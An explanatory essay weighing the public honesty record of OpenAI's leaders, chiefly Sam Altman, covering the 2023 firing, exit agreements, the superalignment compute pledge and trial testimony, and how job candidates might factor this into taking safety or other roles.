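# How much the honesty record of an AI company's leaders should count when deciding whether to trust or join it

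## What is known about the candour of OpenAI's leaders

Someone weighing a job offer from a frontier AI company, one of the few firms that build the most capable general AI models, has to decide how far to believe its leaders. They will talk about resources for safety research, room to disagree, and what the company would do if a model proved dangerous. A candidate can verify very little of that before signing, but can more easily look up what the same leaders promised in the past and what happened to the people who relied on them.

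The honesty record of the leaders of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, is unusually public. Most of it concerns Sam Altman, the chief executive, and the central issue is candour, which means telling people what they need to know for their decisions. A leader can fail at that by lying or by keeping quiet. Some claims are documented, meaning that a contract, a signature or an admission by OpenAI establishes them. Others are alleged, meaning that people who were there describe what happened but no public document settles the matter. Altman or others in a position to know also dispute many of the claims.

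### The board and the firing

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit with the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at every kind of mental work, benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it restructured to raise capital, and the nonprofit's board kept control. According to OpenAI (2023), most directors were independent, the independent directors held no equity, and the board's basic duty was to advance the mission. The board could dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, but according to Helen Toner, one of the independent directors, he was also its main source of information about the company. Directors in that position can oversee only what they hear about, so a chief executive who leaves things out weakens their control even if no single omission does much harm.

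On 17 November 2023 four of the six directors removed Altman: Toner, the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, Quora's chief executive Adam D'Angelo, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. They announced that they had done so because he was "not consistently candid in his communications with the board", but gave no example. About 95% of the staff then signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft and complaining that the directors had never provided written evidence. Sutskever publicly regretted his part. Altman returned within about five days, under a new board that Fortune (2023) called more favourable to him. Its two new members were Bret Taylor, formerly chair of Twitter's board, who led it, and the former Treasury Secretary Larry Summers. D'Angelo kept his seat when Toner and McCauley left.

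The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to look into whether the directors who fired Altman were right about him. The firm's lawyers reviewed more than 30,000 documents and held dozens of interviews, and OpenAI published a short summary in March 2024. According to the summary, the directors fired Altman because of a breakdown in trust, not because of concerns about product safety, the pace of development, or the company's finances. WilmerHale found that the directors had acted within their discretion, but hastily and without hearing Altman's side, and that his conduct "did not mandate removal".

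WilmerHale confirmed that the directors' announcement accurately described their reasons for firing Altman, but the published summary contains no finding on whether he had misled them.

### Toner's account

Toner first gave examples in May 2024, on the podcast The TED AI Show. She said that for years Altman had withheld information, misrepresented what was happening at the company, and in some cases engaged in "outright lying to the board" (Fortune, 2024). Her examples vary a lot in strength. *An evaluation of Helen Toner's interview on the TED AI Show* checks her claims one by one against the public evidence. It is useful because it is, on the whole, more sceptical of her than most commentary at the time.

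The best-known example is that the board learned of ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 from Twitter. Altman has not denied this. He replied that OpenAI had regarded the launch as a low-key research release, and that the underlying model, GPT-3.5, had already been available for about eight months. Other reporting supports his account of the company's expectations. Employees bet on how many users ChatGPT would have in its first week, and the highest guess was 100,000. Not telling the board was a real omission, but it looks worse in hindsight than it would have at the time.

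Toner also said that Altman had not told the board that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, a venture fund in the company's name. His ownership is documented. OpenAI said that putting the fund in his name had been the quickest way to start it, that the arrangement was always temporary, and that he had no financial interest in it. He gave up ownership by April 2024. Zvi Mowshowitz, a newsletter writer on AI and one of Altman's most persistent critics, asked for clarification on these two examples and reported confirmation that Altman had withheld the information but had not lied about it. Toner's claim that Altman "constantly" said he had no financial interest in the company is harder to support. The closest public statement in the *Evaluation* is his answer to a senator that he had no equity in OpenAI, which was true but left out indirect interests.

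Her other two examples do involve false statements. One is that Altman several times gave the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes. This would be the most relevant example for anyone considering a safety role, a job whose main purpose is to reduce the risk of severe harm from AI. In 2024, however, she gave no date, document or description of what he had said.

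Toner's other claim concerns her own board seat. In October 2023, after she published a research paper that Altman considered damaging to OpenAI, he began asking directors about removing her. People with knowledge of the conversations told the New York Times that he said McCauley wanted Toner gone, and that McCauley called this "absolutely false" when other directors asked her. The Wall Street Journal's sources put it more mildly, saying he had "left a misleading perception" of another director's view. Altman disputed the claim, saying he "very significantly" disagreed with Toner's recollection. If true, this allegation is the most serious of the four, because it describes a chief executive deceiving the board that supervised him in order to remove one of its members.

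Toner was wrong to say that Altman had been "fired" from Y Combinator, the startup investor he ran before OpenAI. Paul Graham, its co-founder, answered that Altman had been running both organisations, that Y Combinator asked him to pick one, and that he agreed to leave. "We didn't want him to leave, just to choose one or the other," Graham wrote. Graham had already told the Wall Street Journal in December 2023 that "fired" was the wrong word, so Toner could have checked. The mistake is a reason to discount what she repeated from press reports, but it has less bearing on what she saw as a director.

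Taylor and Summers replied for the new board in The Economist to an article Toner and McCauley had just published there. According to Reuters' *OpenAI responds to warnings of self governance by former board members* (2024), they wrote that in six months of nearly daily contact they had found Altman "highly forthcoming on all relevant issues". They also relied on the WilmerHale review's finding that safety concerns had not driven the firing. Marcus, in *Disturbing and misleading efforts to defame Helen Toner through misdirection*, objected that they were rebutting a charge nobody had made, because the old board's stated complaint was about candour. The objection seems right. Altman's openness with new directors, just after he was publicly fired for lacking candour, is also weak evidence of how he had treated the previous ones.

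Taylor also pointed to the 95% of staff who had signed a letter asking for Altman's return. Toner said they signed because they believed the only alternative was the company's collapse, many stood to make money from an approaching share sale, and some feared retaliation. She has not shown that these motives account for most of the signatures. But even if all the signatories sincerely wanted Altman as chief executive, they complained in the same letter that they had not seen the evidence, so they could not have known what he had told the board.

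### The exit agreements

In the same month, Kelsey Piper, a journalist at Vox, reported why former employees had said so little in public. The evidence is mostly contracts, which Piper obtained and published. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI: Exodus* (2024) reproduces the key clause and Piper's explanation of how the system worked.

1. OpenAI paid many employees largely in "profit participation units", a form of equity. Holders could sell them only at tender offers, which are sales events that the company itself runs.
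2. Under the paperwork that employees signed on joining, anyone who left had sixty days to sign a "general release of claims". Otherwise the company would cancel their units, including vested ones, meaning those they had already earned. A general release is normally just a waiver of the right to sue, and none of the people Piper interviewed had given the line much thought.
3. On leaving, they received a long contract under that innocuous name. It contained a non-disparagement agreement, a lifelong promise not to criticise OpenAI even on the basis of public information. It also contained a non-disclosure agreement (NDA) that covered the contract's own existence.
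4. Some had only seven days to sign, as Gizmodo reported from the Vox documents, despite the sixty in the original terms.
5. When departing staff objected to the threat of cancellation, Piper reported, OpenAI raised the prospect of shutting them out of future tender offers. They would then own equity that they could not sell.

One person close to the company told Piper that they knew of nobody who had refused to sign before Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left in April 2024 and was prepared to lose equity worth 85% of his family's net worth. Outsiders who had taken former employees' silence as a good sign before then were relying on people who could not legally criticise the company.

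Altman wrote on 18 May that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would, and that the provision should not have been in any document. He added, "I did not know this was happening and I should have." Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told employees that the provision dated from 2019, that the team had caught it about a month earlier, and that the delay was his fault.

Vox then published documents that are hard to reconcile with these accounts. Business Insider noted that Altman had signed incorporation papers, dated 10 April 2023, that set out the company's powers over former employees' equity. Kwon had signed a separation letter under which holders of vested units "are required to sign a release of claims agreement within 60 days", according to the Vox article, as quoted by Hasnain. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, signed the restrictive exit agreement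 itself. Piper found a version with his signature from 29 April 2024, when, by Kwon's account, the team had already noticed the problem.

A signature shows that someone had the chance to know what a document said, but chief executives do sign papers they have not read, so it is possible that Altman did not know about the provision. That is harder to believe because the provision was so far from routine. A California employment lawyer told Vox that threatening to claw back vested equity was "egregious and unusual". Altman's point that OpenAI never cancelled anyone's units does not answer the complaint, because if the threat got everyone to sign, OpenAI had no need to carry it out.

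In an April 2025 declaration to a federal court, the former OpenAI researcher Todor Markov called Altman "a person of low integrity who had directly lied to employees" about how much he knew (Fortune, 2025). Markov now works at Anthropic, a competitor, which is a reason for some caution. The terms and the threats are documented, but what Altman knew about them remains disputed.

OpenAI backed down within days of the documents' appearance. It told former staff in a memo that it had not cancelled and would not cancel vested units, and that it would not enforce the non-disparagement terms. It removed those terms from its standard exit paperwork and released former employees from them, except where the promise had been mutual. One former employee, whose account appears in *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, was free to criticise the company but apparently still barred from mentioning that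 the agreement had ever existed. The former employee asked the human resources department for permission to mention it, and the company agreed. The memo did not address who could take part in tender offers.

### The promise of computing power

Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI that same May. He and Sutskever had led the superalignment team, which the company set up in July 2023 to find ways of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. When the team launched, OpenAI publicly pledged it "20% of the compute we've secured to date", to be used over four years. Compute, the processing time of specialised chips, is the main resource such research uses. When he left, Leike wrote that his team had been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". TechCrunch, citing a member of the team, reported that OpenAI had often refused requests for even a fraction of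 the promised amount. OpenAI dissolved the team the month Leike left but continued alignment research in other groups.

In April 2026 Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz published a long investigation of Altman in the New Yorker, which Mowshowitz quotes extensively in *OpenAI #16* (2026). Four people who had worked on the team or closely with it told Farrow and Marantz that it actually received between 1 and 2% of the company's compute. A researcher added that most of this was on the oldest cluster, with the worst chips. The team's researchers believed OpenAI was reserving better hardware for work that made money, which OpenAI disputes.

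The two percentages have different bases. The pledge concerned the compute that OpenAI had secured by July 2023, while the four people were describing a share of the company's total compute, which was growing. But 2% of the total would have matched the pledge only if the total had grown tenfold during the team's ten months of existence. OpenAI could also have argued that most of the allotment was still to come, since the pledge had more than three years left. But Farrow and Marantz report that when Leike complained to Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, she told him to stop pressing because the commitment had never been realistic.

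The pledge is documented, and the evidence for the shortfall is several consistent accounts from insiders. Murati's reported answer bears most on candour. Companies often miss targets because circumstances change, and outsiders can forgive that. But if OpenAI's leaders never thought the target realistic, they misled people from the day they announced it, and some of those people made career decisions based on it. Leike told the New Yorker that the pledge had been "a pretty effective retention tool".

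### Later reporting and sworn testimony

The same investigation drew on two private collections: about seventy pages of Slack messages and other material that Sutskever had gathered for the board in 2023, and notes by Dario Amodei, who left OpenAI in 2020 and co-founded Anthropic. Farrow and Marantz acknowledge that neither contains "a smoking gun". Much of the material concerns minor incidents, such as Altman allegedly offering the same job to two people, but some is more serious. Amodei's notes describe negotiations over a Microsoft investment, in which he had insisted on preserving OpenAI's pledge to join forces with another project under certain conditions. He then found a provision that let Microsoft block any merger. By this account, Altman denied that the provision existed until Amodei had read it aloud and made a colleague confirm it. Altman says he does not remember this.

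Another episode makes Toner's vague claim about safety processes somewhat more concrete. Farrow and Marantz report that Microsoft had released an early version of ChatGPT in India before a mandatory safety review was complete. Altman briefed the board for many hours without mentioning it, and McCauley heard about it only because an employee took her aside as she left the meeting. Withholding information is a less serious charge than making the false statements Toner had described, but this charge is specific, and Jacob Hilton, then a researcher at OpenAI, recalled the episode on the record.

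Farrow and Marantz also raised doubts about the WilmerHale review. Altman told them he believed every director who joined after his return had received an oral briefing on its findings. A person with direct knowledge called that "an absolute, outright lie", and some directors thought the open questions might call for another investigation. Some of the article reflects better on Altman. Daring Fireball's *Let Us Learn to Show Our Friendship for a Man* (2026) credits him with giving the reporters numerous interviews, and Mowshowitz finds his account of his break with Elon Musk, another OpenAI co-founder, more accurate than Musk's.

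Several of these people testified under oath in Musk's lawsuit over that break, which accused OpenAI and Altman of abandoning the nonprofit mission that Musk's donations had supported. Sutskever gave pre-trial evidence on 1 October 2025. The *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, which reached the press that November, shows Musk's lawyer questioning him about screenshots from a memo he had written for the board. At the trial in May 2026, Sutskever confirmed that the memo accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. Reuters reported his testimony that he had spent about a year gathering the evidence, wrote the memo at the board's request, and had discussed removing Altman with Murati "for a long time". In recorded testimony quoted in International Business Times UK's *Jury Throws Out Musk's OpenAI Lawsuit in Under Two Hours*, Murati described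 her concern as Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person".

Sworn testimony now supports the substance of Toner's 2024 statement that two executives had come to distrust Altman. She also said they had sent the board screenshots to show why. Press reports identified the two as Sutskever and Murati, but their lawyers denied that either had approached the board about him. Both denials may have been accurate in a narrow sense, since directors seem to have approached the executives.

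Sutskever is not a neutral witness, since he wanted Altman out for at least a year before the vote and has since founded his own AI company. But he testified that his stake in OpenAI is worth about $7 billion, so he had a lot to lose by damaging it. He said he later signed the letter for Altman's return to try to keep the company from being destroyed, so he may still have believed everything in the memo. His account and Murati's are also less independent than they look, because the two had been talking to each other for a long time.

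Toner told the court that the board had acted on "a pattern of behavior" rather than a single cause (Fortune, 2026). Musk's lawyers cited eight witnesses who had questioned Altman's honesty. Under cross-examination, Altman replied, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson" (Invezz, *Verdict delivered, cracks exposed*, 2026). On 18 May 2026, after about two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors found for OpenAI because Musk had sued too late, and the judge adopted their advisory verdict. The jury did not rule on the merits (Goldman, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026), so no court has made a finding on Altman's honesty, despite three weeks of testimony about it.

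## The case for giving a pattern of misleading statements heavy weight

With no verdict to rely on, a candidate has to decide how much weight to give a set of partly disputed incidents. Mowshowitz has made the fullest case for giving them a great deal, and he advises employees, recruits and business partners to ask whether it still makes sense to trust OpenAI's statements. In several newsletter posts, he gives four main reasons, any one of which a reader can accept while rejecting the rest. He argues that the incidents count together even if each has an excuse, that gag agreements made former employees' silence uninformative, that OpenAI recruited people with promises it then broke, and that forgetting what Altman did because he kept his job would reward him for it.

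### Adding up the incidents

Toner said in her podcast interview that Altman could explain any single incident, but that the directors stopped trusting him because the incidents accumulated. Mowshowitz reasons similarly. He considers the failure to tell the board about ChatGPT's launch a lapse in process that was not very serious on its own, but he thinks that people who consider the incidents separately end up judging Altman only by the worst one, or even by the weakest. In 2026 he applied the same argument to the New Yorker investigation, in which Farrow and Marantz conceded that each alleged deception "might, in isolation, be greeted with a shrug".

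A pattern of misleading statements can deserve heavy weight even if each one has a plausible innocent explanation. Suppose a candidate starts out thinking there is a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4, that a company's leaders are not candid. The candidate then hears of five incidents, each of which could be innocent but is twice as likely to happen if the leaders are not candid. By Bayes' rule, each independent incident doubles the odds that they are not.

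| Independent incidents | Odds that the leaders are not candid | Chance that they are not |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 4 | 20% |
| 1 | 1 to 2 | 33% |
| 2 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| 4 | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 5 | 8 to 1 | 89% |

No single incident would take the candidate past 33%, but all five together lead to 89%.

The result depends heavily on the factor of two. If each incident were one and a half times as likely under leaders who are not candid, five incidents would put the probability that the leaders are not candid at about 65%. A low factor may be appropriate for incidents that came to light because reporters and lawyers spent years looking for them. That much scrutiny would turn up some embarrassing episodes for almost any chief executive, so the candidate has to estimate how many a similar search would find at a company with candid leaders.

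It also matters whether the incidents are independent. If the five stories amount to two, retold by different people, the chance is 50%. The evidence about Altman has this problem. Musk's lawyers could cite many witnesses at the trial, including a former director who, according to DW, described a "toxic culture of lying", but several of the witnesses against Altman were colleagues describing the same period, and some had relied on each other. Sutskever testified that most or all of the screenshots in his memo came from Murati. In an exchange quoted by Mowshowitz, Sutskever says Murati also told him that Altman had set her against Daniela Amodei, then an OpenAI executive. The memo also included a claim about Altman's departure from Y Combinator that Murati attributed to Brad Lightcap, and Sutskever never checked it with Lightcap. He told the lawyers that he had since learned how important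 firsthand knowledge is.

Some of the record comes from outside that dispute, however. The exit agreements are contracts, and most of the people who signed them had no part in the firing. Amodei's notes describe events from before he left in 2020. Members of the superalignment team described the missing compute, although Sutskever co-led the team. A fair count might be three or four independent episodes, which would mean 67% or 80% in the example. Even that could be too high for Altman personally, because nobody has established what he knew about the exit agreements.

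### What silence was worth

Before May 2024, an outsider could reasonably have discounted the complaints about OpenAI because hundreds of people had left and very few had criticized it. Mowshowitz argues that the exit agreements removed this reassurance.

Suppose the same invented candidate, who sees a 20% chance that the leaders are not candid, hears no complaints from former staff. If former staff stay silent 90% of the time under candid leaders, since most have no complaint, but only 30% of the time under leaders who are not candid, then silence is three times as likely under candid leaders and lowers the 20% to about 8%. But if the company makes everyone sign a gag agreement, staff might stay silent 95% of the time under candid leaders and 90% of the time under the others. Silence is then very weak evidence of candor, and the chance stays near 19%. A candidate who was reassured by the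 silence and later learned of the agreements should therefore go back up from 8% to 19%. Counting the agreements themselves as an incident would raise the figure further.

Mowshowitz thinks the silence of departing researchers is still some evidence against an emergency, because they would presumably have broken their contracts if they had believed OpenAI was about to cause a catastrophe. He is more worried that the company will handle a later, more dangerous stage irresponsibly, and people who fear that have no obvious moment at which to risk everything by speaking.

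People also had reasons besides the agreements to stay quiet. One former employee, who had signed an agreement and later worked with METR, a group that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, commented on *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* that financial penalties had never affected their decisions. The commenter thought other pressures had more effect across the industry: ordinary confidentiality agreements, the informal ways AI companies can make life harder for critics and their colleagues, and researchers' wish to appear neutral. If so, the 30% in the example is too low for any frontier AI company, and the lack of public criticism was always less reassuring than it seemed.

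Current employees may also have reasons for caution. In June 2024 thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published a letter asking for protection for employees who warn about risks. All four signatories then working at OpenAI were anonymous. Joshua Achiam, also at OpenAI, replied that employees had always been free to worry about AI risk in public, with the support of the companies' leaders, as long as they did not reveal confidential information. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI #8*, doubted that this was the only limit. The four anonymous signatures show that some employees feared retaliation, but four people are a very small share of the company.

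People who cannot speak can still resign, and Mowshowitz gives resignations more weight. Leaving a well-paid job is a costly signal, one that is expensive to fake. In *OpenAI: Exodus* he lists seven safety researchers who left within six months, at a time when the superalignment team had about twenty members. The list is weaker evidence than it first appears. OpenAI fired two of the seven, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information. Sutskever publicly expressed confidence in the company's leaders when he left for a project of his own. Mowshowitz accepts that the departures of Sutskever and Leike, taken alone, could have been fallout from the failed firing of Sam Altman.

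*Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* proposed a way to make former employees' silence informative again. The idea came from the "warrant canary", a sentence on a company's website stating that it has never received a secret government demand for customers' data. If a demand arrives, the company deletes the sentence, and readers can infer the demand without the company disclosing it. In the OpenAI version, former employees who were free to criticise the company would say so publicly, and the organisers would record it in a spreadsheet. The more people did this, the more conspicuous the others' silence would become. Mowshowitz had suggested a simpler version, in which people would "like" a particular Twitter post to show that they were not under a non-disparagement agreement.

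The organisers estimated that more than 500 people might have signed the agreements, and found only five who had publicly reported their release. The others were not necessarily still bound by the agreements. Some may never have seen the request or may have preferred to stay out of the argument, and at least one thought he needed permission to mention his release. The method also differs from a true warrant canary, because people had not, before signing, posted a statement that they could later take down. It is most useful for individuals, because once someone has confirmed that they are free to speak, their lack of complaints starts to count in the company's favour.

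### Promises to recruits

People who take a job because of a promise have usually given something up before they learn whether the company will keep it. Mowshowitz therefore thinks that OpenAI's broken promises should matter most to people now considering its job offers. According to the New Yorker's reporting, which Mowshowitz quotes, Altman assured early hires that OpenAI would always be a nonprofit, and programmers accepted much lower pay to join. In October 2025, OpenAI reorganised as a for-profit company in which the nonprofit holds 26%.

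The compute pledge is closer to what a safety researcher would hear today. Aschenbrenner, who had joined the superalignment team, said OpenAI used the pledge heavily in recruiting, and that breaking it was part of a wider habit of not keeping commitments. OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner, which gives him a motive to be harsh, but Leike also described the pledge as a way of retaining staff. Kokotajlo's case is less clear. He joined hoping that OpenAI would invest much more in safety as its models improved, and in 2023 he told Altman that the company should "pivot to safety". He says Altman claimed to agree, but little changed. Disappointing a hope is different from breaking a promise, but a chief executive who agrees with a worried employee and then does nothing also gives that employee a false picture.

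This part of the argument does not depend on proving that anyone lied. A researcher who moves to a new city for a promised fifth of the compute and gets a fiftieth has the same problem whether the company deceived them or changed its mind. The argument supports only a narrow prediction about promises of resources for safety work, and some more recent evidence points the other way. In 2026 an OpenAI researcher who posts as roon said that the alignment team was one of the company's largest research programmes and among those with the most compute. Mowshowitz thinks the team's work is worth doing, but he sees it mostly as a way to improve current models and doubts that it is a serious plan for controlling much more capable ones.

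### Refusing to forget

When Toner gave her examples in May 2024, Taylor said the new board was disappointed that she "continues to revisit these issues". Mowshowitz disagreed that Altman's return had settled the matter. If people stop counting misconduct once the person responsible has won, an executive who has misled a board does best to fight for the job and keep the evidence hidden until people lose interest. He thinks it plausible that Altman would have stayed fired if former employees had been free to speak in November 2023. That is speculation, but the agreements did keep potential witnesses quiet in the week when their evidence would have mattered most.

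This argument is about incentives, and it gives an individual candidate less guidance than the others. One person's refusal of a job will hardly change how executives behave, although many refusals might. The argument also doesn't settle whether past conduct predicts future conduct. People do change, and a change in Altman would be a good reason to give the events of 2023 less weight, but the fact that he won is not. According to people on a call shortly after the firing, directors pressed him to acknowledge a pattern of deception and he replied, "I can't change my personality." Altman does not recall saying it. The remark may have been exasperation rather than an admission, but it hardly suggests that he intended to act differently.

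### Achiam's defence of Altman

In 2024 Achiam said that the directors who fired Altman meant well and did not deserve hatred, but that Altman's faults were not serious enough to justify dismissing him. He added that even if dismissal had been right, the directors owed everyone affected a clear and convincing explanation. Mowshowitz agrees about the explanation but disagrees about the seriousness of the faults, because he thinks a board must fire a chief executive who lies to directors to change the board's membership.

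A candidate does not have to decide between them. Removing Altman came close to destroying the company, so a director could reasonably demand stronger evidence before doing that than a candidate needs before being cautious about a job. Mowshowitz's position shows that the two questions can have different answers. In November 2025 he wrote that he would not swap Altman for a generic replacement executive, but he also described "a rather severe (even for his peer group) lying and manipulation problem".

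Achiam's later statements are a more direct challenge. In 2025, when he was OpenAI's head of mission alignment, he predicted that the record would show Altman to be "no more flawed than anyone, more virtuous than most". Seetharaman, reporting on the 2026 trial, quotes Achiam's testimony that in all his direct experiences with Altman, "he's been honest with me". Achiam had recently criticised some of the company's legal tactics in public, so he does not defend it reflexively. His testimony is evidence against Altman deceiving everyone he deals with. But Murati's complaint was that Altman told different people different things, and someone who always heard a consistent story would not be in a position to notice that.

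Some of Mowshowitz's readers questioned his judgement because he had praised Altman before becoming so critical. About two months before the May 2024 disclosures, he had written that he liked Altman and that Altman tried to do what Altman himself believed was good. One reader asked for a retrospective on what had gone wrong with his evaluation. Another pointed out that the same passage also warned that, by all reports, nobody could trust what Altman said. The disclosures therefore made Mowshowitz give more weight to doubts about Altman's honesty that he had already expressed. His earlier warmth makes it harder to dismiss his criticism as long-standing hostility. It also suggests that a candidate who feels reassured after meeting Altman should not rely much on that feeling.

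### Whether AI executives need a higher standard

Many people respond to the allegations by saying that all chief executives behave this way. Mowshowitz thinks Altman is worse than his peers, but neither he nor his opponents offer a systematic comparison. The best evidence for comparing OpenAI with other companies concerns its exit agreements. Several people in the technology industry said they had signed non-disparagement terms too. Piper replied that terms in an offer letter are very different from terms presented without warning to someone who is leaving, in exchange for equity they have already earned. The only other major company where she found similar behaviour was TikTok. A lawyer who drafts employment agreements argued to Mowshowitz that OpenAI's practice was mostly standard, but even this lawyer objected to the seven-day deadline and to treating a "release of claims" as a lifelong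 ban on criticism.

If the conduct were normal, that would be a reason not to single out OpenAI when choosing between companies, but it would not make its promises more believable. A candidate who thinks most chief executives mislead their staff should ask all of them to put more in writing.

Others accept that the behaviour may be typical but say it is still not good enough. One commentator whom Mowshowitz quotes said people should "demand better of the guy who thinks he's building the machine god". The case for a stricter standard is strongest where outsiders cannot check what a company's leaders tell them and have to rely on their word. The signatories of the June 2024 letter pointed out that AI companies held much private information about the abilities and risks of their models, and had only weak obligations to share it with governments.

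Altman has accepted a version of this argument. Farrow and Marantz asked him whether running an AI company came with "an elevated requirement of integrity". They reported that until recently he had answered such questions with a clear yes. This time he added that there are "a lot of businesses that have potential huge impact" on society, good and bad. He later sent a statement that began, "Yes, it demands a heightened level of integrity." The spoken answer is not unreasonable, since people who run banks or drug companies can also do great harm. But the written one makes it hard for his defenders to appeal to the norms of other industries. A month later, a lawyer asked him on the witness stand whether he was completely trustworthy, and he answered, "I believe so," according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026). That answer doesn't help establish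 whether he is honest, since a dishonest executive would say the same.

### Mowshowitz's career advice

Mowshowitz gave his main advice to job seekers before the May 2024 disclosures, in *Zvi Mowshowitz on sleeping on sleeper agents*, a podcast interview with 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers that do good. He said that taking a safety role is very reasonable if the candidate has checked that the company does legitimate safety work and that the work will not end up as capabilities work, which mainly makes AI models more powerful. He strongly opposed doing capabilities work at OpenAI or Google DeepMind to build career capital, the skills, contacts and reputation that make someone more useful later, and called that plan "indefensible and insane" for anyone who shares his view of the dangers. He said people could get experience with AI at many companies that were not advancing the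 most powerful models, and that several years at a leading one would probably change their values. The host, Rob Wiblin, found the question far less obvious. He said that some of the people whose career advice 80,000 Hours usually trusts think it insane not to take almost any role at a leading AI company.

This advice has little to do with candour. It applies equally to OpenAI and DeepMind, and its main objection is to the work itself. After the disclosures, Mowshowitz added reasons specific to OpenAI. He advised even people who think the fears about AI are overblown not to work there, partly because the company could decide when they could sell their equity. He warned safety researchers that OpenAI might use their presence to improve its reputation, and that most of them would be less willing than Kokotajlo to give up a fortune to speak. He also said that anyone who can get a job at OpenAI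 can get plenty of others.

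## The case for judging the role as well as the leader

Even Mowshowitz accepts that some safety roles are worth taking. In *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023, last substantially revised in August 2024), 80,000 Hours also bases its advice on a distinction between roles: some jobs reduce the risk from AI whoever runs the company, and others do good only if the company deserves to succeed. The charity guesses that securing powerful systems is beneficial however irresponsible the company is, but that working in communications "very much isn't".

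Security work helps the public even if the company's leaders mislead everyone around them, because a powerful model, if stolen, may end up with people who take no precautions. The company also has commercial reasons to want this work done, so the employee doesn't have to rely on anyone's good intentions. A press officer or product manager, by contrast, helps the company grow and move faster, which makes things worse if its leaders are reckless.

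80,000 Hours puts four kinds of work in the first group: technical safety research, some governance research, designing the company's rules for releasing models safely, and information security. The second, much larger group includes research aimed at making models more powerful, along with most jobs in business, product, marketing, fundraising, sales and operations. The charity recommends avoiding these jobs unless you trust the company's leadership and structures enough to "feel awesome about them being a force for good". A leader with a record of misleading people would struggle to meet that standard.

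The guide also has advice for people who do join. It warns that a company's employees believe in its plans more than outsiders do, partly because skeptics are less likely to work there. So a candidate should look for costly signals, such as large expenditures and corporate deals, and give less weight to what staff say. After joining, people should keep friends outside the company so that they don't talk only to people whose incomes depend on its success. They should also be ready to quit, which means having savings and being willing to give up unvested equity.

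Mowshowitz told 80,000 Hours on its podcast that its guidelines were "very wrong", mainly because of what they said about career capital. The charity also discloses a connection to the industry. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded its largest funder, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, who owns equity in both Anthropic and OpenAI. This connection is a reason to check the charity's reasoning, but the argument about security doesn't depend on who makes it.

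### An invented example

Suppose a candidate has an offer from a government institute or a nonprofit that tests AI models, and rates the good that job would do at 6 on some scale. The candidate also has offers from a frontier AI company whose leaders will keep their word with probability p. All the numbers here are invented.

| Role at the company | Value if leaders keep their word | Value if they do not | Expected value | Better than the outside job when |
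|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security | 10 | 8 | 8 + 2p | always |
| Safety research | 10 | 2 | 2 + 8p | p is above 0.5 |
| Communications | 10 | −10 | 20p − 10 | p is above 0.8 |

The security role is worth taking even if there is no chance that the leaders will keep their word, while the communications role is worth taking only if that chance is above 80%. Safety research is in between, because a researcher depends on the company for compute and for a say in what happens to the results.

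The earlier calculation about Altman's record gave a 67% or 80% chance that the leaders are not candid. If leaders who are not candid also break their word, p is about 0.33 or 0.2. The candidate should then turn down the communications and research roles and take the security role.

But the result for security depends on the role being worth 8 under bad leaders. If it were worth only 5, because the work lent those leaders respectability or left the employee unable to speak afterwards, p would have to exceed 0.2. Much of the public argument about OpenAI's jobs has been about how much lower the values in the third column should be.

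### The job board dispute

Many people in effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways to do good, use the job board run by the charity 80,000 Hours. In July 2024, the pseudonymous forum writer Raemon (2024) asked the charity to remove all OpenAI jobs from the board, in a post titled *80,000 hours should remove OpenAI from the Job Board*. Raemon cited the broken compute promise, the exit agreements, Toner's account, and former employees' doubts about the company's safety culture. Raemon argued that OpenAI had already had its chance to be "taken on faith" and now had to prove that joining it to help was worthwhile.

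Raemon thought some people might do good at OpenAI if they had a plan for dealing with its culture and could keep their own judgement under pressure. But Raemon also thought that very few people had those skills, and that those who did would hear about the jobs from colleagues, so a public advertisement would mostly reach people who lacked them.

Conor Barnes, who runs the job board, replied the same day. He agreed that OpenAI had shown "a significant level of manipulativeness" and said he had lost confidence that it would prioritise existential safety, meaning the prevention of catastrophes that could end or permanently cripple humanity. But he said the board listed roles and did not endorse organisations. Since the May disclosures he had cut the OpenAI listings to information security and direct safety work. On information security, he expected even a reckless company to want to keep its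 models from competitors. He also thought the safety jobs were worth filling even if the people in them lacked political power and played "second fiddle to capabilities work".

This was a real change. Another commenter, Remmelt, quoted a February 2024 statement in which 80,000 Hours said it listed lab roles, even those outside safety, because they could be the best step for some readers. When the charity's trust in OpenAI fell, it stopped listing the jobs that depended most on trust and kept the others, in line with its own rule.

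Raemon conceded that the case for security roles was reasonable but still argued for delisting them, because OpenAI had exploited the effective altruism community and the community should respond with pressure instead of free recruitment. When a commenter questioned how much leverage the community had, Raemon agreed that it had basically none, which leaves the pressure argument weak. Raemon's other worry, that the listings distort what readers believe about OpenAI, doesn't depend on leverage.

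Several people doubted that readers would notice the difference between listing a job and endorsing an employer. Owen Cotton-Barratt suggested splitting the job board into one section for organisations that 80,000 Hours was happy to endorse and another for any role that might do good. Habryka, another commenter, preferred blunt warnings. He compared the charity to a rating agency, which is useless if it can't publish a bad rating, and drafted a notice that likened working at OpenAI to joining a tobacco company in the hope of reducing the harm it does.

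Elizabeth, a commenter on both forums where the post appeared, asked who the safety job listings were for. OpenAI is the best-known AI company, so anyone qualified to do safety research there would already know it was hiring. Jeff Kaufman, who otherwise defended the board's approach, said he was not convinced the listings improved anyone's plans. This is a good argument against advertising the jobs, but it doesn't help a qualified person who already has an offer decide whether to accept it.

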